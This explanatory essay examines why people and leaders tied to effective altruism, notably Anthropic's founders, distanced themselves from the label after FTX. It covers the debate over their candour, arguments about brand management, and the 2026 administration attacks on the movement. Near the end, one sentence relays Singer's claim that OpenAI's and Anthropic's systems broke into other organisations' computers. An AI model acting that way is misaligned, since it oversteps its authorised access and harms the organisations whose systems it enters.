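While Effective Ventures' lawyers were interviewing witnesses about FTX, some effective altruists responded to the scandal by dropping the label. They were distancing themselves from the whole movement, though many kept the same friends and jobs and worried as much as ever about AI. The argument has been about what such people tell reporters about their connection to the movement, and it has centred on Anthropic, whose founders have known leading effective altruists for well over a decade.

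### "EA-adjacent"

People who call themselves "EA-adjacent" mean that they are close to effective altruism, through its ideas, its social circles or their work, but do not consider themselves effective altruists. The phrase is older than the scandal. One EA Forum member, a supporter since 2012, recalled becoming EA-adjacent "before it was cool". After a well-known rationalist blogger's followers attacked a journalist, the member looked into the blogger and found material about race that seemed to them contrary to the movement's values. The member also thought that prominent effective altruists made weak excuses for the blogger.

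Matt Reardon, an effective altruist, wrote in *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma* that people who would happily have called themselves effective altruists before FTX collapsed in November 2022 now called themselves "adjacent" or dodged the question. He labelled his essay "incomplete speculation", and nobody seems to have counted how many people changed their description. But Alix Pham, who organises the movement in Switzerland, had also written that it had become normal not to affiliate with it publicly.

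Reardon thought it was fine for people to leave quietly by no longer posting on the forum, never mentioning the movement and discussing AI safety in terms that anyone could accept. He objected to how some of them responded when someone who already knew their history asked about it.

### What Anthropic's leaders said

In March 2025 Wired asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, about effective altruism. She said she was "not the expert" on it and did not "identify with that terminology", and that her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early and helps write the principles that guide its Claude models, said she had met effective altruists there but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization or anything".

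Daniela Amodei later gave a fuller answer, comparing herself to people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" but have no political affiliation. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, had said in a 2023 podcast that he did not consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it", according to Shultz (2026) in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. In October 2026 The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that he "says he is not part of it".

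The record of their ties is long:

- Dario Amodei signed the Giving What We Can pledge in 2010, while he was a student, as Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026) recounts. That year he explained in a guest post for GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded, how he had decided where to give $10,000. He had leaned towards a group that prevented tuberculosis in adults, guessing that an adult's death was two or three times as bad as an infant's, but gave the money to VillageReach, which improves access to vaccines. He later shared a house with Karnofsky and advised Open Philanthropy.
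- Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025. On their 2017 wedding website the couple said they were "both excited about effective altruism" and asked for donations to charities that GiveWell recommended.
- Askell was the 67th person to sign the pledge. She was formerly married to MacAskill.
- At least 50 current and former Anthropic employees have signed it, including the co-founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark, according to a Wall Street Journal count that Infobae relays.

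The early investments by Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried are a further tie.

Some of these ties are weaker evidence than they seem. The pledge Dario Amodei signed committed him to fighting poverty in developing countries, and the movement had not yet adopted the name "effective altruism" when he signed it. His sister's marriage is a family matter, and people often disagree with their spouses, but the couple's wedding website used the movement's name and expressed both partners' enthusiasm for it.

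Anthropic's stated values are closer to effective altruism than its leaders' interviews are. The first is to strive for decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". That wording could pass for MacAskill's, and it is the kind of maximising that Karnofsky had warned about in 2022. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, told an audience in April 2025 that when he and Dario Amodei were doctoral students sharing a car, they had talked about investigating which charitable causes "could do the most good". KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* quotes the remark, which is close to a textbook definition of effective altruism. Kaplan made it only weeks after the company's president had called the term outdated.

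### The complaint about candour

*Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025), posted on the EA Forum on 30 March 2025, set out many of these ties. It also listed Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, who was one of the trustees with a say over Anthropic's board. The author did not ask the company to brand itself as an effective altruist organisation and accepted that the Amodeis were entitled to reject the label. But the author thought it dishonest to suggest there were no strong ties, when a spokesman could simply say that many employees were motivated by the movement's principles. The post gained 319 votes.

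The post's main argument was that if Anthropic's leaders are evasive about something anybody can look up, it is harder to believe them when the stakes are higher. Many people regard Anthropic as the most responsible of the leading AI companies and rely on it to be truthful about dangers that outsiders cannot check. This is a reasonable worry but a fairly weak inference, because plenty of people who would never hide a safety problem are guarded with reporters about their social circle.

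A commenter thought Daniela Amodei was probably telling the truth when she said "I don't identify with that terminology." But the commenter could not believe that she, as Karnofsky's wife, was no expert on effective altruism, and did not see how the term could be outdated when institutions he had founded were still thriving. She may have been modest in saying she was "not the expert," since she is married to one. Her description of the term as "outdated" looks less accurate since The Economist ran a cover story on effective altruism in October 2026.

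An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist replied to the post but did not defend the answers. The employee knew many colleagues who identified the same way, and thought the movement influenced Anthropic far more than almost any other large firm, though far less than an effective altruist organisation. The employee said the quotations gave "a pretty misleading picture" in isolation, but also that it is hard to look good when a journalist picks out your most hypocritical public statements. This objection applies better to Askell than to Daniela Amodei, whose three short sentences all gave the same impression.

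Some members disliked critics citing the wedding website. One thought that anyone outside the forum would find it unfair, and said that several people had refused leadership jobs in the movement because they did not want forum users scrutinizing their private lives. Others answered that critics had no interest in the marriage and cited the site only because it contradicted something she had chosen to tell a reporter. The site was relevant, but losing those candidates harms the movement, and checking leaders' interviews against their wedding websites will lead them to give fewer interviews.

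### Reardon's alternative answers

Reardon thought the Wired answers were "comically misleading", though he declined to call them lies and acknowledged that the magazine might have quoted them unfairly. He then drafted replies that the two women could have given without embracing the movement.

In one version, the speaker says she was involved with effective altruism for several years and has a lot of sympathy for its core ideas, but sees Anthropic's work as distinct from them. In another, she says she avoids ideological labels but knows the movement well and is happy to have colleagues who identify with it. His version for Daniela Amodei mentions that her husband is prominent in the movement and that she limits her own involvement to giving part of her income to effective charities.

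All three are guarded, and Reardon admitted that they are not fully candid. They work because each contains a true statement about the past or present that a reporter could check. They also show how little Anthropic's leaders needed to concede. Dario Amodei's phrase from two years earlier, "very sympathetic to a lot of it", would have passed Reardon's test.

Reardon offered several explanations for why intelligent people kept giving worse answers. He thought people born between about 1985 and 2000 had learned at university to fear guilt by association. Some had probably hired communications advisers who told them not to offend anyone, a caution MacAskill later criticised as a "PR mentality". Others may have privately defined "real" effective altruists as overconfident, risk-neutral utilitarians hungry for influence, so that they could truthfully say they were not effective altruists.

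That last explanation reverses the "no true Scotsman" move. After FTX collapsed, some members defended the movement by saying that Bankman-Fried was never truly an effective altruist. A person with Reardon's private definition instead treats someone much like Bankman-Fried as the typical effective altruist and excludes himself. Both moves redefine the group after a scandal without telling the listener, who most likely takes "effective altruists" to mean the people who go to the conferences and write on the forum.

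Reardon thought the deepest cause was trauma. Early members had watched a student philosophy club grow into a global movement with more than $40 billion behind it, then saw it lose over half the money and its most famous supporter within days. He thought they felt responsible for a fraud they could not have prevented, and imagined that the rest of the world blamed them too, when most people had barely heard of effective altruism.

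The trauma theory fits some forum members better than it fits Anthropic. Reardon was describing people who had proudly used the label and then dropped it, whereas the Amodeis had never publicly embraced it. A company can also avoid an unpopular association without being traumatised. Another commenter pointed out that many more effective altruists were now close to power, where people have tactical reasons not to say what they think.

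Reardon's claim that outsiders hardly cared was also too confident. Many people in the technology industry blamed effective altruism when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that by September 2026 a Trump adviser's memo was circulating in the White House that attacked the movement and named Dario Amodei as one of its builders. It also reported that Anthropic had been working to distance itself from the movement. But the memo's author easily found the ties, which supports Reardon's practical advice even if he misjudged how much outsiders cared.

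### Reasons for keeping away

Ozzie Gooen, who had helped list possible reforms after FTX, thought Anthropic's distance was good for both sides. Bankman-Fried "wouldn't shut up about EA", he wrote, because the association helped FTX's image. Several effective altruists had privately worried that he was using the movement for publicity and that it would suffer if he fell. Anthropic was doing the opposite, keeping "about as much distance from EA as they semi-honestly can". Gooen thought an AI company could easily have a scandal, and he would have been more nervous if Anthropic had built its reputation on the movement's name.

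A critic of the Wired answers replied that keeping a distance was fine, but that implicitly denying what one knew or had done was harmful because it made the speaker look shifty and effective altruism look toxic. The critic thought it would be better in every way to say that there had been some overlap, and that effective altruism was a nice philosophy but not the company's guiding one. Gooen agreed, saying that he had mixed feelings about the quotations himself and was not defending deception.

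Gooen also overestimates what silence about the name can protect. Bankman-Fried damaged the movement partly because he had advertised his membership, and partly because charities had budgeted for his money. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and charities are already preparing for donations from its staff, as KSL reports. If the company collapsed in disgrace, charities that depended on the gifts would be in trouble whatever its founders had called themselves.

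Disagreement with the movement is a better reason for declining the label. A forum member pointed out that many effective altruists who work on AI safety consider it an open question whether anyone should try to build AI that matches or surpasses humans, while Anthropic is already trying. The member thought that distancing themselves from the movement's opinions on AI probably mattered more to Anthropic's staff than distancing themselves from FTX. The Anthropic employee also noted that some of the company's strongest opponents came from the movement.

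The disagreement has since sharpened. The day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, announced that it had signed a public statement accusing the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) describes a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders, so the statement does not represent effective altruists as a group. Still, it shows that people can share Anthropic's stated fears and completely reject its strategy. If Daniela Amodei had this disagreement in mind in 2025, she could easily and creditably have answered that many effective altruists thought her company should not exist.

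Others had left because their leaders disappointed them. The member who became EA-adjacent early suspected that many people felt the same after FTX, reasoning that the leaders had either known something was wrong with Bankman-Fried and kept quiet, or had not known and were incompetent. Someone who leaves for this reason is not trying to protect their reputation, and may be more willing than a loyal member to talk about the past. This member admitted to sharing effective altruists' values when outsiders mocked them, because the outsiders usually criticized the wrong things.

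The name also covers people with little in common. The same member compared using it to being a liberal Episcopalian and admitting that you are a Christian to somebody who has only ever met Mormons. A development economist said that other development economists take "I am an EA" to mean a concern with cost-effectiveness, which is accurate. A stranger in the San Francisco Bay Area takes it to mean a fear of AI, which the economist doesn't share. The economist therefore uses the label with other development economists but not with strangers in the Bay Area, and does nothing to hide it.

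This is a good reason for someone who donates malaria nets to give up the label, but a poor one for the leaders of an AI safety company, because what the listener wrongly guesses about the economist would be true of them.

Some members of the movement think its ideas spread better without a name. One wrote that any group identity gives opponents a target, and that effective altruism will have succeeded when people routinely compare charities by their results without belonging to anything. The same member recommended saying "I have been influenced by effective altruism" and never "I am an effective altruist". Another would be glad to see politicians adopt the movement's good ideas without crediting it, as long as they did not deceive anyone about their links to it.

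Dario Amodei's writing on charity could serve as an example. In a January 2026 essay, he argued that wealthy people have an obligation to help and called the belief that philanthropy is useless "cynical and nihilistic", according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. The article reports that he cited the Gates Foundation and an American government programme against HIV as proof that philanthropy saves lives. Those examples will reach many readers who would stop at the words "effective altruism". But readers who do not know where a writer's ideas come from cannot look up the objections to them.

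### Pham's free-rider argument

Pham argued that quiet departures, however sensible for each person, hurt everyone connected with the movement. Those who leave this way are free riders, meaning they enjoy a shared benefit without contributing to it. They get jobs, grants, training and friends through effective altruism, but if they do not mention it, nobody credits the movement with their good work. Reporters do trace the links when something goes wrong, so the public hears about effective altruism mainly in connection with scandals. That makes the label more embarrassing, and more people drop it.

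Suppose 100 people have links to the movement that anyone can look up. If they all use the label openly, each suffers a small loss, say 2 points, from missed opportunities and awkward conversations. Each time someone drops the label, everyone's loss grows by 0.1 points, because the movement looks stranger when fewer ordinary people admit to being part of it. Someone who has dropped the label always loses 1 point less than someone who has kept it.

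| People still using the label | Price paid by each of them | Price paid by each person who has dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | n/a |
| 99 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 0 | n/a | 11.0 |

Whatever the others do, each person is 0.9 better off leaving. The first to leave makes each of the other 99 worse off by 0.1, a total loss of 9.9. If everyone reasons this way, each loses 11 instead of 2. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and so did Pham.

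When only a handful of people admit to being effective altruists, listeners will judge the whole movement by them. To describe this, Pham borrowed the idea of a "token" from the scholar Rosabeth Moss Kanter, who found that when an organisation had very few women, their male colleagues treated each one as representative of all women.

Pham had seen speakers turn down event invitations because of the movement's name, though one offered to come if Pham used a different one. Pham's affiliation had also contributed to at least one job rejection. As a counterexample, Pham cited an AI governance organisation that had always been open about its founders' ties to the movement and its funding from Open Philanthropy. After the upheaval at OpenAI, its contacts asked its staff to help them understand the events rather than shunning it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from the organisation's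 own leaders, who could not easily learn of people who had quietly decided to avoid them.

The example assumes that people who drop the label remain exposed, which Pham's critics could reject. Anthropic's founders do remain exposed, because their pledges, investors and marriages are on record, but a junior civil servant who once attended a reading group does not. If people who dropped the label lost nothing, all 100 would do better to drop it than to keep it and lose 2 each. One commenter suggested that the best collective choice might be to rebrand completely. The commenter guessed that about 90 per cent of news articles mentioning effective altruism were negative, and wanted to see data before making what might be a useless sacrifice.

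It is also unfair to call someone a free rider for leaving a movement they disagree with, or for refusing to share the blame for decisions they had no part in. Some people object to the label itself. One long-standing organiser gladly acknowledged the movement's influence but found it arrogant to call oneself effective and altruistic. Pham had anticipated this objection by asking people to acknowledge an "affiliation" rather than an identity. That is much easier to agree to, but the label would still disappear if everyone did only that.

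Whether Anthropic is a free rider depends on which benefits to the movement one counts. A forum member objected that the company had given plenty back, since its early investors had made fortunes, its founders had promised to give away most of theirs, and its researchers had published a great deal of safety work. All this benefits the movement in money and research but not in reputation, which was the subject of Pham's argument.

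### Declining a label, denying a tie, changing one's mind

People who say "I'm not an effective altruist" are describing themselves, and outsiders can seldom prove them wrong. If they say they hardly know the movement, documents from their past can contradict them. Those who say they used to believe in it and no longer do should also have changed their work and donations.

By this standard Dario Amodei was candid in 2023, when he declined the label but acknowledged his sympathies. The 2026 report that he was "not part of it" is harder to judge, because the newspaper paraphrased him. The claim is defensible if he meant that he does not identify with a movement that has no formal membership, but anyone who took it to mean that he had no connection would be badly mistaken. Shultz, who is hostile to effective altruism, thinks both siblings are "full of it". That is too harsh on Dario, who admitted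 his sympathies on a public podcast.

When Daniela Amodei declined the label in 2025, she gave the impression that she knew the movement only slightly, though none of her three sentences was a flat denial. She later corrected that impression by comparing effective altruism to a political ideology and admitting an overlap. Forum members noticed the improvement but disagreed about its cause. One suspected that she could not repeat her Wired answers because people had laughed at them so much, while another saw the same position with better public relations. The comparison still omits her marriage to one of the movement's founders, which most reporters would want to hear about.

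Askell was talking about her employer, not herself, so she did not deny her own history, but she did understate Anthropic's ties to effective altruism. Saying she had "met" effective altruists there is an odd way to describe a company where dozens of people have signed the movement's best-known pledge, as she has.

There is little sign that any of them changed their minds about the underlying ideas. The seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth about $112 billion at the flotation price, according to KSL. Andrew Carnegie gave away most of a fortune long before effective altruism existed, so the founders' choice of recipients will be better evidence of their beliefs than the amount they promised. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's filing calls the pledge voluntary and revocable.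 Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Once they can, their donations will show what they believe more reliably than anything they have told reporters.

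## Explaining the shared ideas, or avoiding them

People who drop the effective altruist label can still say what they believe. Several effective altruists have complained that this rarely happens, and that people whose views have changed little since FTX collapsed now explain less of their reasoning to the public. If the complaint is right, those people partly retreated from explaining their views while continuing their work. In the autumn of 2026 the Trump administration attacked effective altruism by name, and the movement's defenders had to decide how much to explain.

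### Looking after the brand

MacAskill made the complaint in October 2025, in an EA Forum post that began as a memo for a meeting of the movement's leaders. He wrote that after FTX the core of the movement had adopted a "PR mentality", asking what is good for effective altruism's brand when it should be asking which ideas are true, important and neglected, and how to spread them. He did not claim to know what the right decisions had been just after the collapse, but he thought the habit had continued after the emergency was over.

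He thought it had failed even as public relations. After a couple of years of talk about improving the brand, he could see little result except that online discussion had dwindled and more people thought of effective altruism as a "legacy movement". He also thought the habit corrupted people's judgement. If the best projects do many times more good than the average one, a group that gets its focus slightly wrong may do a tenth of the good it could have done, so in his view it should not avoid a question just because the answer might look bad.

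MacAskill called the movement "intellectually adrift". He found the EA Forum underwhelming and thought most of the people who used to supply its ideas had abandoned it. Effective altruists and the "EA-adjacent" were still producing a great deal of analysis, he wrote, but in conversations, private chat channels and unpublished documents. He also expected new donations worth billions of dollars, so some very large decisions would rest on reasoning that outsiders had little chance to dispute.

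Published plans from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) support part of this. Its first head of communications started in September 2022, and after FTX failed, CEA said one of the team's two main goals was to help protect the brand, so that outsiders would have an "accurate, and positive" impression. It also took advice from a public relations firm. In its strategy for 2025 and 2026, CEA admitted that the movement had been in a "defensive crouch" and had "let critics define us", and promised "honest and positive messaging". It argued that a better reputation would let effective altruists work elsewhere "without needing to hide or disguise their ideas or associations", which implies that some of them had felt that need.

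A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) who left in March 2026 asked what "honest and positive" requires when something true about the movement is not positive. CEA has published some unflattering facts, at least about itself. In its report on 2025, it conceded that its work on the brand had achieved little outside the community, and that the brand seemed to have stabilised without its help. Some of the silence was also due to a lack of staff, as CEA had only one full-time employee working on communications until March 2025.

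Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had criticised PauseAI's rhetoric, agreed that the PR mentality was harmful but thought it was much older than the FTX scandal. He wrote that effective altruism's brand had become so toxic that people used the name as a political accusation. He argued that effective altruists had long told people who didn't share their priorities that they ought to feel bad, and had long treated communication as a way to gather money and recruits. In his view, people eventually notice when they are being handled, so FTX and campaigns by opponents in the technology industry did more damage than they could have done to a better-liked movement.

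Mowshowitz thought MacAskill still had the habit himself, since he praised the movement's recent growth in members and money. Mowshowitz pointed out that these are resources and don't measure how much good the movement does. He also accused MacAskill and Robinson of criticising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, because they thought it made effective altruism look bad. A LessWrong reader had the same impression of Robinson's review but thought MacAskill had examined the arguments and found them too weak to support the book's conclusion. The reader is probably right about MacAskill, who says he thinks an AI takeover is much less likely than some of his colleagues do. But a critical review is poor evidence of either honest disagreement or brand management, because the two can look the same from outside.

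Some evidence supports Mowshowitz on the timing. CEA hired its head of communications two months before FTX failed, because people in the movement already worried that nobody was in charge of how it presented itself.

### Whether to keep teaching the reasons

Matt Reardon, who had criticised people for calling themselves "EA-adjacent", wrote in a later essay that people who used to identify as effective altruists now said only that they worked on AI safety, a trend he called a "tidal wave". His main example was 80,000 Hours, which had once taught people to compare causes and had now decided to concentrate on AI, as though the comparison were finished.

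Reardon accepted that nobody has to advertise where their ideas came from, and that a label can hinder an alliance. He was more worried that people would forget their reasons. He cited an introductory course run by BlueDot, an organisation that trains people in AI safety. The course's most digestible reading on the dangers of AI covered discrimination, copyright and malfunctioning cars before reaching anything he considered a serious risk. More than once, he had met someone who had finished the course and seemed unaware that anybody feared AI could cause human extinction.

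The organisers of such a course may expect to bring up extinction once their graduates have jobs in the field. Reardon doubted that they would, because it is easier to become the mask than to keep remembering that it is one. A commenter described how this could happen to an organisation. It hires outsiders for their expertise and connections, and its culture shifts slightly. The staff who care most about extinction dislike the change and leave, which shifts the culture further. By the time the organisation has the influence it wanted, it no longer wants to use it for the original purpose.

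Reardon's evidence is thin. He opened by describing a retreat where hardly anyone was vegetarian or interested in comparing charities, but he said he had fictionalised it, and the rest of his evidence is a few conversations. The course is a better example, though copyright and faulty cars are also real problems, and a beginner might reasonably learn about them first.

Arden Koehler, who directs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, argued in a memo at about the same time that her team should keep teaching effective altruist ideas and sending people to the movement. Her reasons were practical. Nobody yet knows which projects will make advanced AI go well, so people in the field must keep rethinking their plans. The field is full of money, hype and politics, and a community that talks openly about morality can help its members resist them. Common sense also doesn't settle some of the questions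 AI will raise, such as whether an AI system could deserve rights.

One reader of the memo thought that AI safety could do without effective altruism for only a short time. In this reader's view, people in the past had to be "weird enough" to notice the problem, and soon they would have to decide what kind of future to build, which is a moral question.

Koehler wrote in a personal capacity but said the memo's view helped shape the web team's strategy. That makes it hard to claim that 80,000 Hours as a whole has stopped explaining itself, even though Reardon used the organization as his chief example.

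Teaching the ideas can also turn into recruitment. Koehler praised effective altruism because its methods and goals are always open to revision. A commenter replied that it had already settled its answer on AI, which was to get a good job at an AI company and support Anthropic. The former CEA employee saw something similar while managing grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021. CEA judged the groups mainly by how many members went on to promising jobs, so organisers had an incentive to steer people towards the careers CEA liked. A student in such a group would hear the reasons for a conclusion from an organiser whose funding depended on the student accepting it.

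### One argument with and without the premises

A campaigner can make an honest case for AI safety without mentioning effective altruism, for example when arguing for a one-year delay to the most powerful AI systems so that researchers can test them.

*Without effective altruist premises.* Some of the people building AI say it could kill everyone. The rest of us never agreed to take that risk. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and AI companies should have to do the same, even if this delays them by a year. Someone who cares only about their own family can accept every step of this argument.

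*With effective altruist premises.* Everyone's wellbeing counts equally, wherever and whenever they live. If humanity survives, trillions of people may live after us. Extinction would prevent those lives, so even a tiny reduction in the risk does more good than almost anything else we could do with the year.

Both arguments support the same delay, but one may require it to achieve more than the other. Suppose the one-year delay leads to 8 million deaths because patients get AI-designed medicines later. About 8 billion people are alive today, and suppose another 10 trillion would live in the future.

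| Cut in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved, counting only people now alive | Expected lives saved, counting future people too |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 100 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 10 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 100 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 1 million |

If the delay cuts the risk by 1 in 100, it is worth the 8 million lives it loses whether or not future generations are counted, so a campaigner who leaves them out isn't misleading anyone. If it cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, it loses a hundred times more lives than it saves among people now alive, and only counting future people justifies it. A campaigner who privately relies on future people but talks to voters only about their families is asking those voters to support something they would reject by their own values.

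Most people who campaign on AI risk think it is large, so they can usually make the narrower argument honestly. That argument also reaches people who would never accept the wider one. MacAskill himself wrote that AI safety now has its own institutions and momentum. A legislator who wants to protect constituents does not need a theory about people who may live in a million years. Reardon's worry still applies within the coalition. Those who joined to protect their families and those who joined to protect trillions of future people will agree until somebody proposes a long delay in AI development for a very small gain in safety.

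### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had been attacking the movement for some time. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that Sacks blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. He also accused this network of pursuing regulatory capture, in which companies use regulation to shut out their competitors. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he called the strategy "sophisticated" and "based on fearmongering".

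Effective altruist donors have paid for much of the work on AI safety. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, mentions $30 million that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI in 2017. But openly funding research and advocacy is not a plot, and the theory that warnings about AI serve the AI companies doesn't easily explain why safety groups attack Anthropic.

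In September 2026 the whole administration took up the theme. Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine helped inspire effective altruism, describes what led up to this in a newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. An Anthropic employee resigned, saying that the company's researchers believed AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Three days later Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development.

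Trump called the danger a hoax. In the middle of the month the Defense Department posted on X a picture of him saluting, with the words "Americanism, not effective altruism" across it. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from an ideology that was "pretty dystopian". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" meant to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Hegseth had a particular quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused earlier in the year to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

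Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the post belonged to a series of memes casting effective altruists as the enemy. The White House memo that named Dario Amodei circulated the following week. According to Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, the memo described the movement as "globalist" and cult-like and accused it of putting "shrimp over families". Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

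Forlini thinks the administration was using the movement to discredit a much wider public anxiety about AI before that anxiety led to legislation. Most of the attacks fit that reading, because they are about the kind of people who worry about AI, and they give no reason to think AI is safe. The remark about shrimp is cruder than the others but closer to a real idea. Some effective altruists do spend money on the welfare of farmed shrimp, because they think animal suffering matters and the number of shrimp is enormous.

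The heads of the AI companies responded to the attacks by discussing AI's dangers. In the last full week of September, Amodei and Sam Altman told the United Nations Security Council that no country or company could manage the risks alone, and supported international safeguards. People can agree with that without accepting any effective altruist premise. Although critics named Amodei in their attacks, he was a poor candidate to defend the movement because he had already said he was not part of it.

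MacAskill had predicted that effective altruism would be controversial whatever it did, and had called this liberating, since one more unpopular statement would do it little further harm. The campaign supports his prediction, because three years of careful messaging did not prevent it. But it also suggests that unpopular statements can harm other people. Officials were using the movement's strangest ideas, such as shrimp welfare, against AI regulation in general, including regulation supported by people who had never heard of those ideas.

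### What the defenders defended

Robinson took the attention as a reason to open up rather than retreat, because people were now curious about the movement. In Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he said that the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes" and that effective altruists could better explain how they approach hard trade-offs. He acknowledged that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis, but said "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". He added that global health and development had received much more money for many years.

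Robinson's point about the money corrects a common mistake, but it does not show whether the part of the movement that works on AI, which was the part under attack, is right. The promise to explain the trade-offs better also comes without an explanation of any of them, and the shrimp would have been a good example to start with.

Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The drawback is that nobody can answer on the movement's behalf when the White House makes an accusation.

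Singer came closest to filling the gap. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, he repeated his argument that anyone who would ruin their shoes to save a drowning child should also give money to save children abroad. He cited an estimate that donors' gifts will save more than 340,000 lives, and contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid. He also defended the movement's record on AI, while saying he was "not an AI doomer". He wrote that its members had warned years earlier that AI systems might not do as people wished, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had recently broken into other organisations' computers.

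The essay defends the movement's good works and one of its predictions but leaves out its more contentious premises. Singer says effective altruism does not put shrimp before families, but he doesn't say how to weigh the two. He is more open in his newspaper column, where he writes that animal suffering matters too, and that some effective altruists consider the loss of all future generations a catastrophe far greater than any short-term concern. He says this is the part of the movement that provoked the administration.

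Elizabeth Scharpf, an economist who founded a social enterprise in Rwanda, argued in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering* (2026) that development economists had been measuring which programmes save the most lives long before effective altruists did, and won a Nobel Prize for it. She unintentionally exposed a weakness in defending the movement by its good works. If she is right, a defence based on malaria nets covers mainly what the movement shares with other people and leaves out its distinctive claims about future people and animals.

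The movement's critics have often described those claims more fully than its defenders. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist leader reprinted in the Hindustan Times, lists them plainly. Many effective altruists give weight to people not yet born, even at the expense of the poor today. Some see little moral difference between humans and other animals, and a few think insects matter more in total than people. The Economist admires the movement and thinks the administration finds it easier to "play the nerd than the ball". But it objects that nobody can calculate accurately over trillions of future people, that even a small chance of extinction will outweigh every other concern, and that a person who claims to act for all humanity may stop noticing a neighbour's rights.

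The New Republic attacked effective altruism from the left with a worked example. A programme that helps former prisoners find jobs costs $10,000 a week. If bed nets cost $2 each and every 600 nets save one child's life, the same money would save about eight lives, so a strict effective altruist would have to call the jobs programme harmful. A direct answer would accept the comparison but reject the conclusion. A donor who can fund only one of them should buy the nets, but funding something good that isn't the best option does not harm anyone. Pointing out that effective altruists mean well does not address the argument.

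### Premise, departure and safeguard

That answer has most of what a full explanation needs. A movement that disowns a person, or a caricature of itself, should state the premise it shares with them, the step it rejects, and the safeguard that stops its other members from taking that step.

Someone explaining the concern for shrimp might say that effective altruists think suffering matters whoever feels it, and that a small donation can spare a great many animals. They could add that most effective altruists do not conclude that people should neglect their children, because they compare charities to decide where to donate, not how to treat their families. The safeguard is a limit on how much people are asked to give, such as the tenth of income in the Giving What We Can pledge.

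Few of the responses to the scandals and attacks had all three parts.

| Response | Shared premise | Point of departure | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill on Bankman-Fried, November 2022 | Partly: said FTX had drawn goodwill from ideas he promoted | Yes: FTX's leaders abandoned honesty and moral constraints | Cited principles that already existed and had not prevented the fraud |
| CEA on Bostrom's email, January 2023 | No | Vague: condemned his "words" | None |
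| Brennan on the Zizians, August 2025 | Yes: decision theory and the habit of acting on ideas | Yes: always escalating when threatened | Recommended rules against acts such as murder, however good the argument |
| Yudkowsky on the attack on Altman's home, April 2026 | Yes: superhuman AI threatens everyone's life | Yes: only law can stop it, and lawless violence cannot | Rejected lawless violence, on the ground that it would fail |
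| Singer on the Pentagon's slogan, October 2026 | Only the duty to help strangers | Briefly: he is no "doomer" | None |
| Robinson on the attacks, November 2026 | Called the ideas "strange" without stating them | Only that the movement is more than AI safety | None |

Brennan's article is the only one of these with a clear answer in every column. Yudkowsky comes close, but his safeguard depends on readers believing that violence would fail. Both were writing for themselves, while Robinson was speaking to a reporter, who chose what to print. As someone who runs an organisation, Robinson also had more to lose by repeating an awkward idea publicly. Karnofsky had covered all three columns before there was a scandal, when he wrote that maximising is dangerous and that effective altruists avoid the danger by being moderate.

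Brennan could only recommend a safeguard, whereas Effective Ventures had the power to introduce reforms after FTX failed and did so. But members could read about those reforms without learning which of their own ideas had made Bankman-Fried so easy to trust.

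## What distancing did to trust and reputation

The reforms that followed FTX reached fewer people than the November statements or the long silence. No study has directly measured how any of these responses affected trust in the movement, or separated the effect of the statements from that of the scandals. Everyone who read MacAskill's condemnation of the fraud had also heard about the fraud, and many lost a grant or a job at the same time. Surveys of members and the American public, along with charities' published counts of donors, pledges and readers, mostly show how much standing the movement lost. Only a few of these figures suggest what distancing contributed.

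### What members said in December 2022

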